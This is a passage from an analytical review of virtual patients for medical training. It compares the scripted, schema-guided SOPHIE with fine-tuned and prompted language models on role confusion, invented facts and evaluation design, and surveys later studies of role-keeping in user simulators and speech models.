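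This is a strong argument, but neither premise involves a schema. A program that picked SOPHIE's lines at random would converse badly, but it would not start giving diagnoses. Kane describes neural systems that choose each reply from a list of existing lines instead of composing it. If the list contained only patients' lines, such a system would have much the same protection against role confusion without a schema. It could still mix up the facts, since the lines would come from patients with different medical histories.

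The evidence from SOPHIE also suggests that the protection comes from the prewritten lines. Kane found that when a language model later generated some of the wording, with the schemas still in place, it sometimes answered as the doctor.

Even a scripted system may say words its designers didn't write. Razavi and colleagues explain that LISSA's templates usually include some of the user's words, and Eta's reaction trees can use templates too. Suppose SOPHIE had the template "You mean that …?" and filled the blank from the doctor's sentence. If the doctor said "I'd like to go over your options", she would ask, "You mean that I'd like to go over your options?" Designers can prevent this by switching the pronouns, as ELIZA did, or by using only fixed lines.

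Whether a line suits a patient also depends on where it appears. "I suppose these things can be hard to predict" is harmless in the script. But SOPHIE had just said that she was afraid of getting worse, so the line sounds rather like a doctor's answer to her own fear. Kane and colleagues present it as an inappropriate response to empathy, and a resigned patient might say it, so it isn't a clear case of role confusion. But it shows that checking each line separately isn't quite enough. A misplaced line like this is still a much milder fault than having the patient read out her own scan results.

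### What the schema contributes

The schema's main contribution is control over where the conversation goes. In 2023, Haut and colleagues preferred schemas to a large language model because they could not reliably give users opportunities to practice particular skills without this control.

One of the later version's sessions shows how a schema does this. SOPHIE asks why her pain has been getting worse, giving the doctor a chance to show empathy. If the doctor's reply shows none, she reacts mildly, and if the next one doesn't either, she reacts more strongly. After a third failure she says that she needs a break, and the session stops for feedback. If the doctor does show empathy, she acknowledges it and the session pauses. Picking lines at random could not produce this sequence of responses, even if every line suited a patient.

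Haut and colleagues also cited an argument that large language models are generally not enough for true language understanding. This is a weak reason to prefer Eta, which reacts to certain combinations of words. Kane and colleagues concede that Eta's superficial patterns were not enough to demonstrate understanding. Participants in the 2023 study found SOPHIE's replies relevant to her condition but did not think she understood them.

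### Misread questions, missing facts and conflicting lines

A reply can be in role and exactly as its author wrote it but still be wrong for the conversation. The pattern (0 cancer 3 spread 0) also matches "The cancer has not spread." A designer can put a pattern for negated sentences ahead of it, and Kane's weather example includes one for dislikes. But if no earlier pattern catches the negated sentence, SOPHIE will be upset, as if told that the cancer had spread. The program extracted an incorrect gist clause in about a fifth of the pilot turns.

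If the program misreads a question, SOPHIE can even state a fact that no author wrote. Suppose the scripted answer to "Do you take your Lortab?", a question about her painkiller, is "Yes, every day." If the doctor asks "Do you forget to take your Lortab?" and the program matches this to the first question, the scripted answer now means that she forgets it every day. Writing out "I take Lortab every day" would avoid the false statement, though it would still be an odd answer. So the guarantee against invented content requires a carefully checked script and replies whose meaning does not depend on the question.

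The script also cannot supply facts it does not contain. In an early pilot with practicing clinicians, Ali and colleagues found that participants often asked about SOPHIE's current dosage and the painkillers she had taken before. Nobody had written answers to these questions, so she started talking about her current medication. Four of the eight clinicians who completed the study complained that she jumped between topics, and one called it "a little bit jarring". SOPHIE's reply is still safer than that of a network trained only on dialogue, which might well have invented a dose that could mislead the trainee. But a real patient would often know her dose, and a trainee who gets no answer cannot practice following up on one.

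Adding a topic is fairly quick. Kane and colleagues report that someone without expertise in AI learned the pattern language and was writing new trees independently within a week. A tree for a new topic then took about 15 to 30 minutes. At that rate, the 37 topical trees in the later version would take about 9 to 19 hours, not counting the general trees, the schemas or the time of the palliative care experts who advised on them. LISSA's topics for older adults took about half a day each. Knowing what to add is harder. The designers used transcripts of human standardized patients and a small focus group of medical students to anticipate what doctors would say, but they could not foresee everything.

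Every new line might also conflict with an existing one. If each of the 103 sub-schemas gives SOPHIE just one line, there are 5,253 pairs of lines. Most pairs concern unrelated matters and cannot conflict. But doubling the number of lines roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so the work of checking for contradictions grows much faster than the work of writing. Lines reused from another character may also be false of the new one.

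Kane and colleagues acknowledge that SOPHIE tended to repeat certain responses and occasionally gave inconsistent ones. Even in the conversation about the cancer's spread, which they chose to show the system at its best, she asks about her future in three replies in a row. They attribute these problems to the system's reliance on shallow pattern matching, which takes little account of the conversation as a whole.

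Kane argues that a plan-based system with an explicit store of knowledge would not contradict itself if its rules of inference were sound. That would be a much stronger guarantee than SOPHIE's. To provide it, the program would have to translate each of her lines into facts and compare them with the store before she spoke. Eta can translate gist clauses into logical form, but SOPHIE often chooses her replies without that step, and her lines are stored as ordinary text. In 2022, Kane and colleagues still listed as future work the use of logical inference to make her more consistent. Meanwhile, the people who wrote her lines had to find contradictions themselves.

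## The direct comparison of a scripted patient with a fine-tuned model

In 2022, Kane and colleagues had people rate SOPHIE's replies alongside replies that a fine-tuned network generated at the same points in the same conversations. Their remark that such a network can confuse its role comes from this experiment. SOPHIE scored higher on every question, but no question measured role confusion separately, and none covered invented content.

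### How the comparison worked

The conversations came from a pilot study with 30 medical students that tested whether practice with SOPHIE improves communication skills. Fifteen of the students talked to SOPHIE in two sessions each. These 30 conversations had 397 turns in total.

The fine-tuned model was DialoGPT-medium, the middle of the three sizes that Zhang and colleagues had released. Kane and colleagues trained it on transcripts from the VOICE collection, which they report contains 389 conversations and 109,134 turns, 44,917 of them by patients. SOPHIE's designers had worked from the same transcripts.

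For each turn, the researchers gave the network SOPHIE's previous line and the student's answer and recorded what it wrote next, so no student talked to the network directly.

The researchers then removed 89 turns in which speech recognition had gone seriously wrong, which left 308 items. They recruited 167 native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each item, a rater read the two preceding lines and a reply from "Patient A", and judged it on four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The rater then did the same for "Patient B". Chance decided which system was which, and every item received ten ratings for each statement. The mean scores were:

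| Statement about the reply | SOPHIE | DialoGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is fluent and natural | 4.15 | 3.49 | 0.66 |
| It fits with her having understood the conversation so far | 3.29 | 3.03 | 0.26 |
| It fits her role as a cancer patient | 3.78 | 3.30 | 0.48 |
| Its emotions are appropriate | 3.60 | 3.06 | 0.54 |

All four differences were statistically significant (p = 0.001 or 0.002). The test treats the items as independent, but they all came from the same 15 students, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty somewhat. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain gaps of around half a point across 308 items, though the gap in understanding is the least certain of the four.

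SOPHIE's ratings for understanding formed two clusters, one high and one low, while DialoGPT's were mostly middling, a difference the averages don't show. Kane and colleagues attribute SOPHIE's low cluster to the turns in which Eta found no gist clause.

### How often SOPHIE replied appropriately

Two of the researchers who had designed SOPHIE's patterns also classified each of her turns. They agreed well, with a *kappa* of 0.85 for the gist clauses and 0.71 for the replies (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

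Eta extracted a correct gist clause in 39% of turns, an incorrect one in 20%, and none in 41%. Its *coverage*, the share of user utterances that a rule-based system can interpret, was therefore at most 59%, and about a third of those interpretations were wrong. SOPHIE's reply was appropriate in 49% of turns, a request for clarification in 28%, and inappropriate in 24%. These figures slightly overstate SOPHIE's performance, because the researchers counted a request for clarification as correct when speech recognition had failed.

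When Eta did extract a gist clause, 72% of its replies were appropriate, so most of its failures were in interpreting the doctor's words. Reported accuracies for earlier virtual patients ranged from 60% to 80%. Kane and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the harder type of conversation, in which the patient also takes the lead.

They published no such counts for DialoGPT, so it is unclear whether its replies were inappropriate more often than SOPHIE's (24%), or how many of its failures involved the wrong role. The people who classified SOPHIE's replies had also helped build the system, but they found only half of the replies appropriate, so they don't seem to have been lenient.

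### What the role score can show

Kane and colleagues write that DialoGPT "would sometimes confuse its role in the dialogue", for instance by acting as the doctor. They don't report how often this happened, and all the sample dialogues in their paper are from SOPHIE. The only numerical evidence is therefore the difference of 0.48 in the role score, which is hard to interpret.

People wrote SOPHIE's lines for a patient, so it had very little opportunity to speak as the doctor, but it still averaged only 3.78 out of 5. Raters must have marked it down for something else, such as a vague reaction to grave news, and they could have marked DialoGPT down for the same reasons.

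A rough calculation shows how little the score says about the rate. Suppose raters gave a 1 to every reply in which DialoGPT spoke as the doctor, and its other replies averaged 3.78, the same as SOPHIE's. If r is the share of doctor-like replies, then

mean score = 3.78 − 2.78r

and a mean of 3.30 implies that r is about 17%. If the doctor-like replies averaged 2 instead of 1, r would be about 27%. But if DialoGPT's in-role replies were just less convincing than SOPHIE's, r could be close to zero. The published averages are compatible with all of these.

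The experiment provides even less evidence about invented content. Kane and colleagues did not count false statements in DialoGPT's replies, and a rater could have found a reply fluent, responsive, in role and suitably emotional even if it described a course of immunotherapy that was not in SOPHIE's case. The ratings also could not detect self-contradiction because, as Kane and colleagues acknowledge, they cover only whether a reply suits the previous turn.

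### What else differed between the two systems

Kane and colleagues took the result as evidence of "the advantages of a schema-guided approach". But the schemas were only one of several things SOPHIE had that DialoGPT lacked. People had also written her lines, fitted her patterns to one case, consulted palliative care experts and revised the system after a focus group.

A schema mainly controls where a conversation goes, and a rater who reads two lines and a reply sees almost none of that. The largest gap was in fluency, where lines written by people had an obvious advantage over lines composed by a small network. Even a scripted request for clarification, such as "Could you try saying it again, a bit more clearly?", is perfectly fluent. So the experiment may well have understated what the schemas contributed while giving them credit for the writing.

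To separate the effect of the prewritten lines from that of the plan, the researchers would have needed a third system, such as a network that picked among SOPHIE's lines without following a plan. If that system had matched SOPHIE's role score, the prewritten lines would have been enough to explain it.

Kane and colleagues' other explanation, that people could tailor Eta to a particular character, is more modest and fits the evidence better. It also suggests that giving DialoGPT the written case would improve it.

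### How the test itself may have affected the scores

DialoGPT was trained with the five previous utterances as context but received only two in the test. This probably lowered its scores, especially for role. For example, if the network received only SOPHIE's vague line that "these things can be hard to predict" and the student's answer to it, nothing in her words would show which speaker was ill. Her previous line, about her fear of getting worse, would have shown that she was. The raters also saw only two lines, but Eta had a schema that fixed its role.

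Using recorded conversations favored SOPHIE in one way and DialoGPT in another. The students were answering SOPHIE's questions, and SOPHIE's designers had written patterns for answers to exactly those questions, whereas DialoGPT had to continue conversations it had not started. But before each reply, the researchers gave DialoGPT a proper patient's line from SOPHIE's script, even if DialoGPT had answered as the doctor one turn earlier. In a live conversation, that doctor-like line would have been part of the input, the student might have reacted to it, and the mistake could have spread. The test may therefore have understated DialoGPT's role confusion.

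Removing the 89 turns with speech-recognition errors, 22% of the total, probably helped SOPHIE a little. Kane and colleagues list even minor recognition errors among the reasons SOPHIE's patterns failed, while a network can often make some use of a garbled sentence. But when a sentence is badly garbled, SOPHIE's usual request to repeat it is the right reply, and DialoGPT might have answered with something irrelevant. More importantly, the removal means that the scores describe conversations in which speech recognition works reasonably well.

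The treatment of "not applicable" answers favors SOPHIE more clearly. Raters could choose this option for role and emotion, and the instructions gave "Could you repeat that?" as an example of a reply whose role nobody could judge. The researchers discarded these answers, which is reasonable because doctors and patients both ask people to repeat themselves. But this may have removed many of SOPHIE's failures to understand from her role score. A program that asked for clarification on nearly every turn could get an excellent role score from its few other replies.

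This effect probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If 28% of SOPHIE's replies were requests for clarification, and each counted as a neutral 3 while the rest averaged 3.78, SOPHIE's mean would fall to about 3.56. That would roughly halve the gap but still exceed DialoGPT's 3.30.

DialoGPT-medium was also a weak baseline. It has about 345 million adjustable numbers, or *parameters*, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. Kane explains that it was the largest model the group had the resources to train at the time and that it was a standard model for comparison in dialogue research. A larger model would probably have written more fluent replies and used the context better, so the choice favored SOPHIE on all four statements.

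Kane describes the data as split "20%/80%" between training and validation. The figures are probably reversed, because researchers usually train on the larger part. If they are correct, the network learned from only a fifth of the conversations, which would make the training weaker still. The researchers did help DialoGPT by trying out settings for reply length and repetition and keeping those that gave the best replies on inspection.

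Finally, raters who see one reply at a time can't notice that SOPHIE often repeats herself. This favored her, although it would also have hidden any contradictions between DialoGPT's replies. In 2023, Haut and colleagues reported that the students who had talked to SOPHIE did not find her replies fluent, natural or logical, and thought them unlike those of a real patient. The online raters had given the same system 4.15 for fluency and naturalness. Her voice, her animated face or the turns with recognition errors could explain part of this disagreement, since the online raters encountered none of them. But the students had also experienced the repetitions and the failed requests for clarification.

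On balance the design favored SOPHIE, mainly because of the small network, the shortened context and the discarded ratings. In a fairer test, SOPHIE would probably still have beaten this version of DialoGPT on fluency, but SOPHIE's lead in understanding was small enough that it could have been reversed.

### The journal article and the thesis

*Managing Emotional Dialogue for a Virtual Cancer Patient* (Kane, Giugno and colleagues, 2024) is the journal version of this work. Its abstract reports the same main result, with two changes of emphasis. It now describes the advantages of a schema-guided approach as applying "in this domain", and it ends with the caveat that raters did not find deep understanding in SOPHIE's replies. This is accompanied by a recommendation to combine the framework with more robust methods for language understanding and commonsense reasoning.

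Kane's thesis, whose account of the evaluation draws on the journal article, has the same scores and adds the p-values and the size of the training collection. Its discussion of the results omits the remark that DialoGPT sometimes acted as the doctor, though this isn't a retraction. The same chapter opens by listing false and contradictory statements among the weaknesses of fine-tuned models, but it supports this with a citation and presents it as a reason for building SOPHIE, not as a finding from the comparison.

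The thesis also proposes combining the two approaches. DialoGPT was less natural on average, but Kane judged it more robust on the turns where Eta found no gist clause. The proposal is consistent with the two clusters in SOPHIE's ratings. A system that responds very well when it interprets the input correctly and poorly when it doesn't could gain a lot from a network that responds tolerably to almost any input, provided that the network keeps to the patient's role.

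### Other comparisons of virtual patients

*A randomized prospective study of a hybrid rule- and data-driven virtual patient* (Stiff, White and colleagues, 2022) describes another trial, which kept the prewritten replies and changed only how the program interpreted questions. Students typed questions to a simulated man with back pain. One version used only hand-written patterns to match each question to a prewritten answer. The other added a neural network that sorted questions into several hundred known types, and a small statistical model that selected either the patterns' or the network's result. At the start of each conversation, the software randomly assigned the student to one version without disclosing which.

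The trial collected 5,296 turns from 110 students. The combined version answered correctly more often than the patterns alone, by a margin far too large for chance. Students also repeated fewer questions with it, 209 in 2,799 turns (about 7.5%) against 249 in 2,497 (about 10%). The network alone did worse than the patterns. It could not recognize types of question that were missing from its training data, and the designers had since added dozens of types to the script. The patterns handled many of these, so the two methods partly made up for each other's gaps.

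Neither version composed its own replies, so the trial did not measure how often a generating network breaks role. Stiff and colleagues had ruled out such networks beforehand because they did not trust them to keep the patient's facts straight, a design judgment that the trial did not test. The trial does show that a network can improve a scripted patient's understanding without writing any of the replies. That would have addressed SOPHIE's main weakness while keeping the protection of her written lines.

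Stiff and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of error that the 2022 ratings of SOPHIE combine. When the patient asks the student to rephrase, the student loses some time but learns nothing false, whereas an answer to a question that nobody asked may leave the student with a wrong fact. Making the program ask for fewer clarifications can therefore do harm if the program guesses wrongly instead.

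Their experience also shows that tests on recorded conversations can overstate how well a system will work with live users. In an earlier study using recorded conversations, adding the network had cut errors by nearly half. The combination still helped with live students, but accuracy was well below what they had expected from the earlier study. Much of the shortfall came from questions outside the script, which live students asked far more often. DialoGPT's scores in the comparison with SOPHIE came entirely from recorded conversations, so they are a poor guide to how it would have performed as a patient.

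More recent comparisons tend to involve prompted models, and several differ from the 2022 experiment in ways that limit what they add to it. *Perceived Ratings of AI-Generated and Expert-Reviewed vs Clinician-Developed Virtual Cardiology Patient Scenarios* describes a randomized trial from October 2025, in which 67 students worked through a case written by GPT-5 and 64 worked through one written by clinicians. Both cases ran in the same app and had the same branching structure. The trial therefore compares scripts by two different authors, and neither patient could depart from its script.

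*Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) cites a qualitative study in rheumatology that compared robot patients driven by a language model with computer-based ones. The two kinds of patient differed in physical form as well as software, so a preference for one could be due to either difference.

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared language-model patients with transcripts of human actors simulating respiratory illness. The models reproduced the clinical content fairly closely, but they used a more varied vocabulary, fewer fillers and hesitations, and different emotional expression. No model was closest to the actors on every measure. The study did not check its automated measures against the judgment of clinicians or students, and it did not assess clinical accuracy, so the close agreement on content does not rule out invented details. The results do suggest that a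 script's main advantage is no longer fluency, where SOPHIE's lead was largest in 2022. A prompted model can now sound too polished for a patient, and a scriptwriter can avoid this by writing in hesitations.

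## Measured role confusion in fine-tuned models, and remedies without a schema

The comparison with SOPHIE did not include a count of how often DialoGPT spoke as the doctor, but Shuster and colleagues had published a similar count a year earlier for a larger model in a different setting. That model, with 2.7 billion parameters, mistook its identity in 6.45% of its replies, and at least once in 35.1% of its conversations. People playing the same kinds of characters did so in 1.34% of replies and 5% of conversations.

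### How the 2021 study counted mistakes

The characters came from LIGHT, a text-based fantasy game for which pairs of people had improvised 8,538 training dialogues. Shuster and colleagues took a model that had already learned to converse from Reddit threads and fine-tuned it on these dialogues. In each conversation, the model's input contained both characters' names and descriptions of its own character and the place. The model's only task was to engage its partner while staying in character.

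Crowd workers then held about 100 conversations with each version of the model. They marked every reply that contradicted something, mistook an identity or a location, went off topic or repeated itself, and at the end rated how engaging the model had been. Unlike DialoGPT's raters, who saw only isolated replies, these workers talked to the model live, so a mistake stayed in the conversation and could lead to others.

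"Mistaken identity" is slightly broader than role confusion. In a small sample of the model's mistakes, 58% were replies that treated the partner as the model's own character, as if the mermaid had greeted the sea witch with "Hey there Mermaid". These replies are role confusion, because only the partner could appropriately say them. Another 19% got the partner's identity wrong in some other way, which isn't necessarily role confusion. The rate of role confusion alone was therefore probably somewhat below 6.45%.

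Because human marking is slow, the researchers also trained a *role-playing accuracy classifier*. It reads the setting, part of a conversation and one later line, and predicts which of 427 characters said that line. The line can come from any later point in the conversation, so that the classifier cannot find the speaker by counting alternate turns. One version also identifies the speaker of unfinished sentences.

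A single line gave the classifier little information about who said it. From the line alone, the classifier picked the right one of the two participants 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the characters and setting raised its accuracy to 78%, and adding the earlier conversation raised it to 90%.

The classifier labeled 92.7% of human lines as in character, compared with 87.6% of the model's. Across versions of the model, its scores correlated at −0.76 with the rate of mistaken identity that crowd workers reported. The classifier is useful for comparing models but not for counting mistakes, because it rejects about 7% of human lines, while the workers objected to only 1.34%.

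### How a small rate adds up

If each reply has the same independent chance p of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in n replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 6.45%, the chance of at least one mistake reaches 35% after about 6.5 replies and 74% after 20. Each speaker in the training dialogues has about 6.5 lines on average, so the formula roughly matches the observed 35.1%. The test conversations seem to have been a little longer, since the published percentages fit 50 mistakes in 775 replies, or about eight replies per conversation. For eight replies, the formula gives 41%. The observed share is lower, which suggests that the mistakes were somewhat clustered, with several in some conversations and none in most.

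An error rate that seems tolerable for one reply can still affect most practice sessions. SOPHIE's pilot sessions averaged about 13 turns, and at 6.45% per reply, 58% of sessions that long would contain at least one mistake. Keeping that figure below 5% for 20-reply conversations would require a rate of about 0.26%, or one reply in 390. Even the rate for people in the fantasy game would affect 24% of 20-reply conversations. Rates from the game may not carry over to a clinic.

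Assuming a constant rate may also be too optimistic for long conversations. The classifier's scores for the original model dropped sharply after the first couple of turns, while its scores for people declined gradually. The sharp drop occurred partly because the model's input was limited to the last 128 tokens, which eventually no longer included the description of its role.

### What reduced the mistakes

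Shuster and colleagues tried many remedies, none of which involved a plan for the conversation. The main results were:

| Version | Replies with mistaken identity | Conversations with mistaken identity | Replies with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 128-token input | 6.45% | 35.1% | 76.0% |
| Longer input, 1,024 tokens | 7.35% | 38.4% | 75.0% |
| Unlikelihood training, one token per bad reply | 7.13% | 39.4% | 72.8% |
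| Unlikelihood training, all wrong-speaker tokens | 10.51% | 43.0% | 67.7% |
| Training to identify the speaker as well | 10.00% | 49.0% | 74.8% |
| Re-ranking, 128-token input | 5.56% | 34.7% | 80.3% |
| Re-attending to the profile, 1,024-token input | 4.00% | 23.8% | 83.8% |
| Re-attending and re-ranking, 128-token input | 2.23% | 14.7% | 84.4% |

The longer input did not help, so forgetting the role description cannot be the main cause.

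*Unlikelihood training* lowers the probability of wrong words, whereas ordinary training raises the probability of right ones. During fine-tuning, the model sometimes generated its own reply. If the classifier attributed that reply to the other character, training lowered the probability of the tokens responsible. This made the model's language worse without reducing its identity mistakes. The researchers suspect that the model can make the same mistake with too many other tokens, such as writing "I am your robber" when training suppresses "I am your thief".

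The model that learned to identify speakers but still mistook its own identity used extra layers to predict, from its internal activations, which character was speaking. These layers were right only 39% of the time when the rest of the network was kept fixed. Further training of the whole network made them far more accurate, but the classifier's score for the model's own replies fell from 88.4% to 87.7%.

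The likely explanation is that the new layers did not directly influence the choice of words. They shared the network's activations with the part that generates text, but that part still learned mainly from the loss on the next word, which a change of speaker barely affects. Identifying the speaker is also easier from a complete line than from one still being generated.

The model normally builds ten likely replies in parallel and outputs the most probable. With *re-ranking*, it outputs the one that the classifier scores as most in character. Used alone, re-ranking lowered the rate of mistaken identity only to 5.56% and hardly changed the share of affected conversations. The ten candidates are often near copies of one another, so there may be no good one to pick.

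More varied candidates did not solve this. When the researchers generated candidates by random sampling, the classifier's score rose to about 97%, above its score for people, but the crowd workers found mistaken identity in 8.68% of these replies, more than with no re-ranking. A classifier's score is not a fair test of replies that the classifier was used to select.

The most effective single remedy was an extra attention step. When a network of this type writes a word, it draws on the reply so far and then on the whole input, a process called *attention*. Shuster and colleagues added a step in which the network draws again on the profile alone, meaning the two names, the character description and the setting. The step reuses existing parameters, so the model is no larger. Doing it twice per layer worked best. It cut mistaken identity from 7.35% to 4.00% of replies in the long-input model,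 and contradictions from 7.48% to 4.13%.

The improvement came from leaving out the dialogue. The long-input model's classifier score stayed at about 88% when it attended again to its whole input, including the dialogue, but rose to about 92% when it attended again only to the profile. This fits the evidence that the original model copied identifying words from its partner, since the profile contains the partner's name but none of the partner's lines.

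Combining this step with re-ranking reduced mistaken identity to 2.23% of replies and 14.7% of conversations, about 65% less than in the original model. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers tested many versions, and the same combination with the longer input reduced the rates only to 3.60% and 21.9%, so the best result may be partly luck.

The study also included a system that picked each reply from lines people had written for LIGHT. It showed mistaken identity in 6.14% of replies and 34.7% of conversations, about the same as the original model. The lines came from every character in the game, so this system lacked the protection that SOPHIE gets from having only a patient's lines.

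### Models trained only on the user's side

The LIGHT model had to play hundreds of characters, and only its input text determined which one. A virtual patient always speaks as the patient, so its training can consistently reinforce that role. The closest well-tested equivalent to a virtual patient is a *user simulator*, a program that plays the human user so that developers can test a chatbot.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained two Llama models to simulate users, using 343,951 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The models learned to produce the user's next message, whereas chatbots normally learn to produce the assistant's replies. Their input was the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted. The summary left out details because models given a complete description tended just to repeat it. The models also learned when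 to end the conversation.

To test whether a simulator kept to its role, the researchers began each conversation with a user asking a multiple-choice question. One asked for the nickname of the monster that the beauty loved, and offered "beast", "ugly", "ugliness" and "satellite". GPT-4o, as the assistant, then said that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. A simulator that supplied an answer had taken over the assistant's job. The researchers counted any reply that included one or two of the choices as a failure, and ignored replies that listed all of them, since those just repeated the question. Over 2,000 questions, the results were:

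| Model | Source of the user role | Stayed in role |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Prompt | 77.6% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Prompt | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Prompt | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 38.9% |
| USP-8B, from an earlier project | Fine-tuning | 98.1% |
| UserLM-1B | Fine-tuning | 91.3% |
| UserLM-8B | Fine-tuning | 94.0% |

The prompted models reverted to the assistant's role in roughly 20 to 60% of conversations, and in both model families the larger model did so more often. The fine-tuned models reverted in 2 to 9% of conversations.

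The test covers only one reply to a question designed to draw out a mistake, so a 6% failure rate here is not comparable with the 2021 figure of 6.45% for ordinary conversation. The rule for failures is also strict, because it counts replies that a real user might well give, such as "Is it beast?" Naous and colleagues give no figure for real people, so it is unclear whether 100% would be the right target. But the gap between prompted and fine-tuned models is too wide for these problems to explain easily.

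The researchers recommend starting from a *base model*, one that has had only pretraining, rather than an assistant model. Among simulators with 8 billion parameters, UserLM-8B, which started from a base model, scored 80 out of 100 for human-sounding text, while one that started from an assistant scored 57. UserLM-8B was also better at ending conversations when real users had. But the simulator that started from an assistant stayed in role slightly more often, 95.5% of the time. In this test, fine-tuning on users' messages was enough to keep an assistant model in the user's role, though its style still showed traces of assistant training.

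UserLM-8B did invent requirements in a further experiment, in which simulators brought 65 programming and math tasks to an assistant, ten times each. It added a requirement that was not in the task in 43.8% of conversations, compared with 9.5% for GPT-4o mini and 1.1% for GPT-4o. The additions included test examples, function names, and rules such as not using Python's built-in minimum and maximum. Naous and colleagues treat this as part of the variety that makes the simulator realistic, since real users add requirements as they go. For a virtual patient with a fixed case, the equivalent would be a symptom or allergy that is not in the case.

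### Role switching in newer simulators

Fine-tuning on users' messages did not eliminate role confusion. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) list three common errors in fine-tuned simulators: switching from user to assistant in the middle of an output, copying the task word for word, and repeating an earlier message. The first resembles the hotel customer's slip in the bargaining study.

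The three errors are not reported separately. The quality score is the share of conversations with none of them, so the remainder is an upper limit on the role switching that the automated check detects. UserLM-8B scored 47.6%, so at most 52.4% of its conversations contained a detected switch. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a general chat model given the role in a prompt, the limit was only 0.7%. The true rates could be far lower than these limits, because even real users' conversations scored only 87.9%.

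The 0.7% limit shows that the poor results of prompted models in 2025 do not apply to every current model. However, the tests differ, because GPT-5.6 Sol did not face an assistant that begged for the answer. Long conversations may also be harder. Jeong and colleagues measured a loss of user-like activation that built up over 20 to 40 messages, while Gul and colleagues trained their simulator on conversations with at most five user messages.

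Their own remedy was *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates whole conversations and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score was

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 1 if a conversation has none of the three errors and 0 otherwise, so a single role switch cancels any credit for conveying the task, sounding human and stopping at the right time. After this training, the share of conversations with none of the errors rose from 75.9% to 89.8%, so at most 10.2% contained a role switch, compared with at most 24.1% before.

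Unlikelihood training had also penalized lapses of role, but without success. It lowered the probability of particular tokens, whereas the newer method compared eight conversations for the same task and favored the better ones, whatever words they used. The models are also years apart and the errors are defined differently, so this isn't a clean comparison.

A model can keep to the user's role and still imitate a user poorly. Even after reinforcement learning, only 46.2% of the simulator's conversations were acceptable, meaning that they were of good quality, covered at least 80% of the task's content, ended properly and used natural language. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.7%, mainly because its messages were easy to recognize as machine-written.

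### Speech models as doctor and patient

Some end-to-end models now take in and produce speech without first turning it into text. *Full-duplex* models also listen while they talk, so they can interrupt or murmur agreement. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested how well three full-duplex models hold a role. They connected two models so that each heard the other's voice, gave each a private role description, and recorded one-minute conversations.

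The study used 20 scenarios with a cooperative partner, most of them not medical, and reports the average across them. In one, a doctor called Maria has to diagnose her patient, Sarah, tell her the diagnosis and advise her on what to do that night. Sarah has had a sore throat for four days and is too weak to explain everything at once. A language model read each transcript and judged whether each speaker had behaved as its own character. Full and partial success both counted as staying in role, while never taking up the role or swapping it with the partner's counted as failure.

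By this generous standard, PersonaPlex stayed in role in 51% of its runs, MiniCPM-o in 62% and Raon-SpeechChat in 68%. Five human experts checked a sample of 140 performances, and their majority verdict matched the language model's on 89% of them.

In more than half of its conversations with a copy of itself, PersonaPlex never took up its role within the minute, because it spent much of the time on small talk. Role swaps made up a minority of its failures. Once it had taken up the role, it had only a 16% chance of leaving it by the end of the minute. Raon usually took up its role within 11 seconds but later left it in more than half of its conversations with itself. The scores don't reflect much of this, because a model that drifts out of character still counts as a partial success. A trainee would notice both faults, but Raon's drifting is closer to what Kane and colleagues saw in DialoGPT.

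In a second set of scenarios, the partner kept changing the subject, for example by talking about a neighbor's runaway dog while the other character tried to explain how to rescue a sauce. PersonaPlex's score fell to 29%, while Raon's rose to 83%. Raon may have improved because a chatty neighbor doesn't supply a matching role to copy, as a doctor does for a model playing a patient, but Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation. They found that the model playing the role accounted for most of the variation in role scores, and the model it was talking to accounted for less.

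Text models were also tested on the cooperative scenarios. Qwen3-8B, the language model inside both MiniCPM-o and Raon, stayed in role in 88% of runs when it exchanged written messages with a copy of itself. The speech models therefore lost some of their underlying model's ability to stay in role. The tests were not identical, because the text models had a limit of 240 words instead of one minute and were also told to keep their replies short. Still, the result suggests that further training for one skill, here live speech, can make a model worse at staying in role.

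### Whether fine-tuning causes or cures role confusion

The 2021 study does not settle this, because it did not test the same model before and after fine-tuning. *Flipping the Dialogue* provides a much better comparison. With a prompt alone, Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed in the user's role in 63.3% of tests. After fine-tuning on users' messages, it did so in 95.5%. For the 1-billion-parameter version, the figure rose from 77.6% to 91.1%, so fine-tuning removed most of the role confusion in both cases.

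It probably worked because the model had the same role in every training example. The LIGHT model learned to speak as any character in the game, so its weights could not favor one, and reminding it of its profile partly made up for that. Training a network for live speech teaches it timing and interruption, which does not necessarily reinforce any role.

DialoGPT's lapses into the doctor's voice are harder to explain, because Kane and colleagues had also trained it only on the patients' side. Its small size alone is unlikely to be the reason, since UserLM-1B is only about three times as large. But UserLM-1B also had much stronger pretraining, labels that marked each message as the user's or the assistant's, and a summary of what its simulated user wanted. In the comparison with SOPHIE, DialoGPT was given only two unlabeled lines, with no description of the patient's case. Any of these differences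 could have caused the lapses, and a builder could remove all of them without adding a schema.

Re-attending to the profile and one-sided fine-tuning both reduced role confusion within a single network, which counts against the strong version of the claim that end-to-end models confuse roles by nature. Re-ranking, however, needed a second network to check the first. None of the fine-tuned models has a measured rate of role confusion near the one reply in 390 that a reliable 20-reply conversation would require. The studies also did not test a recent model fine-tuned on patients' lines with speaker labels and the written case in its input, which is the obvious next step after the 2022 experiment.

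## Role drift in prompted large language models

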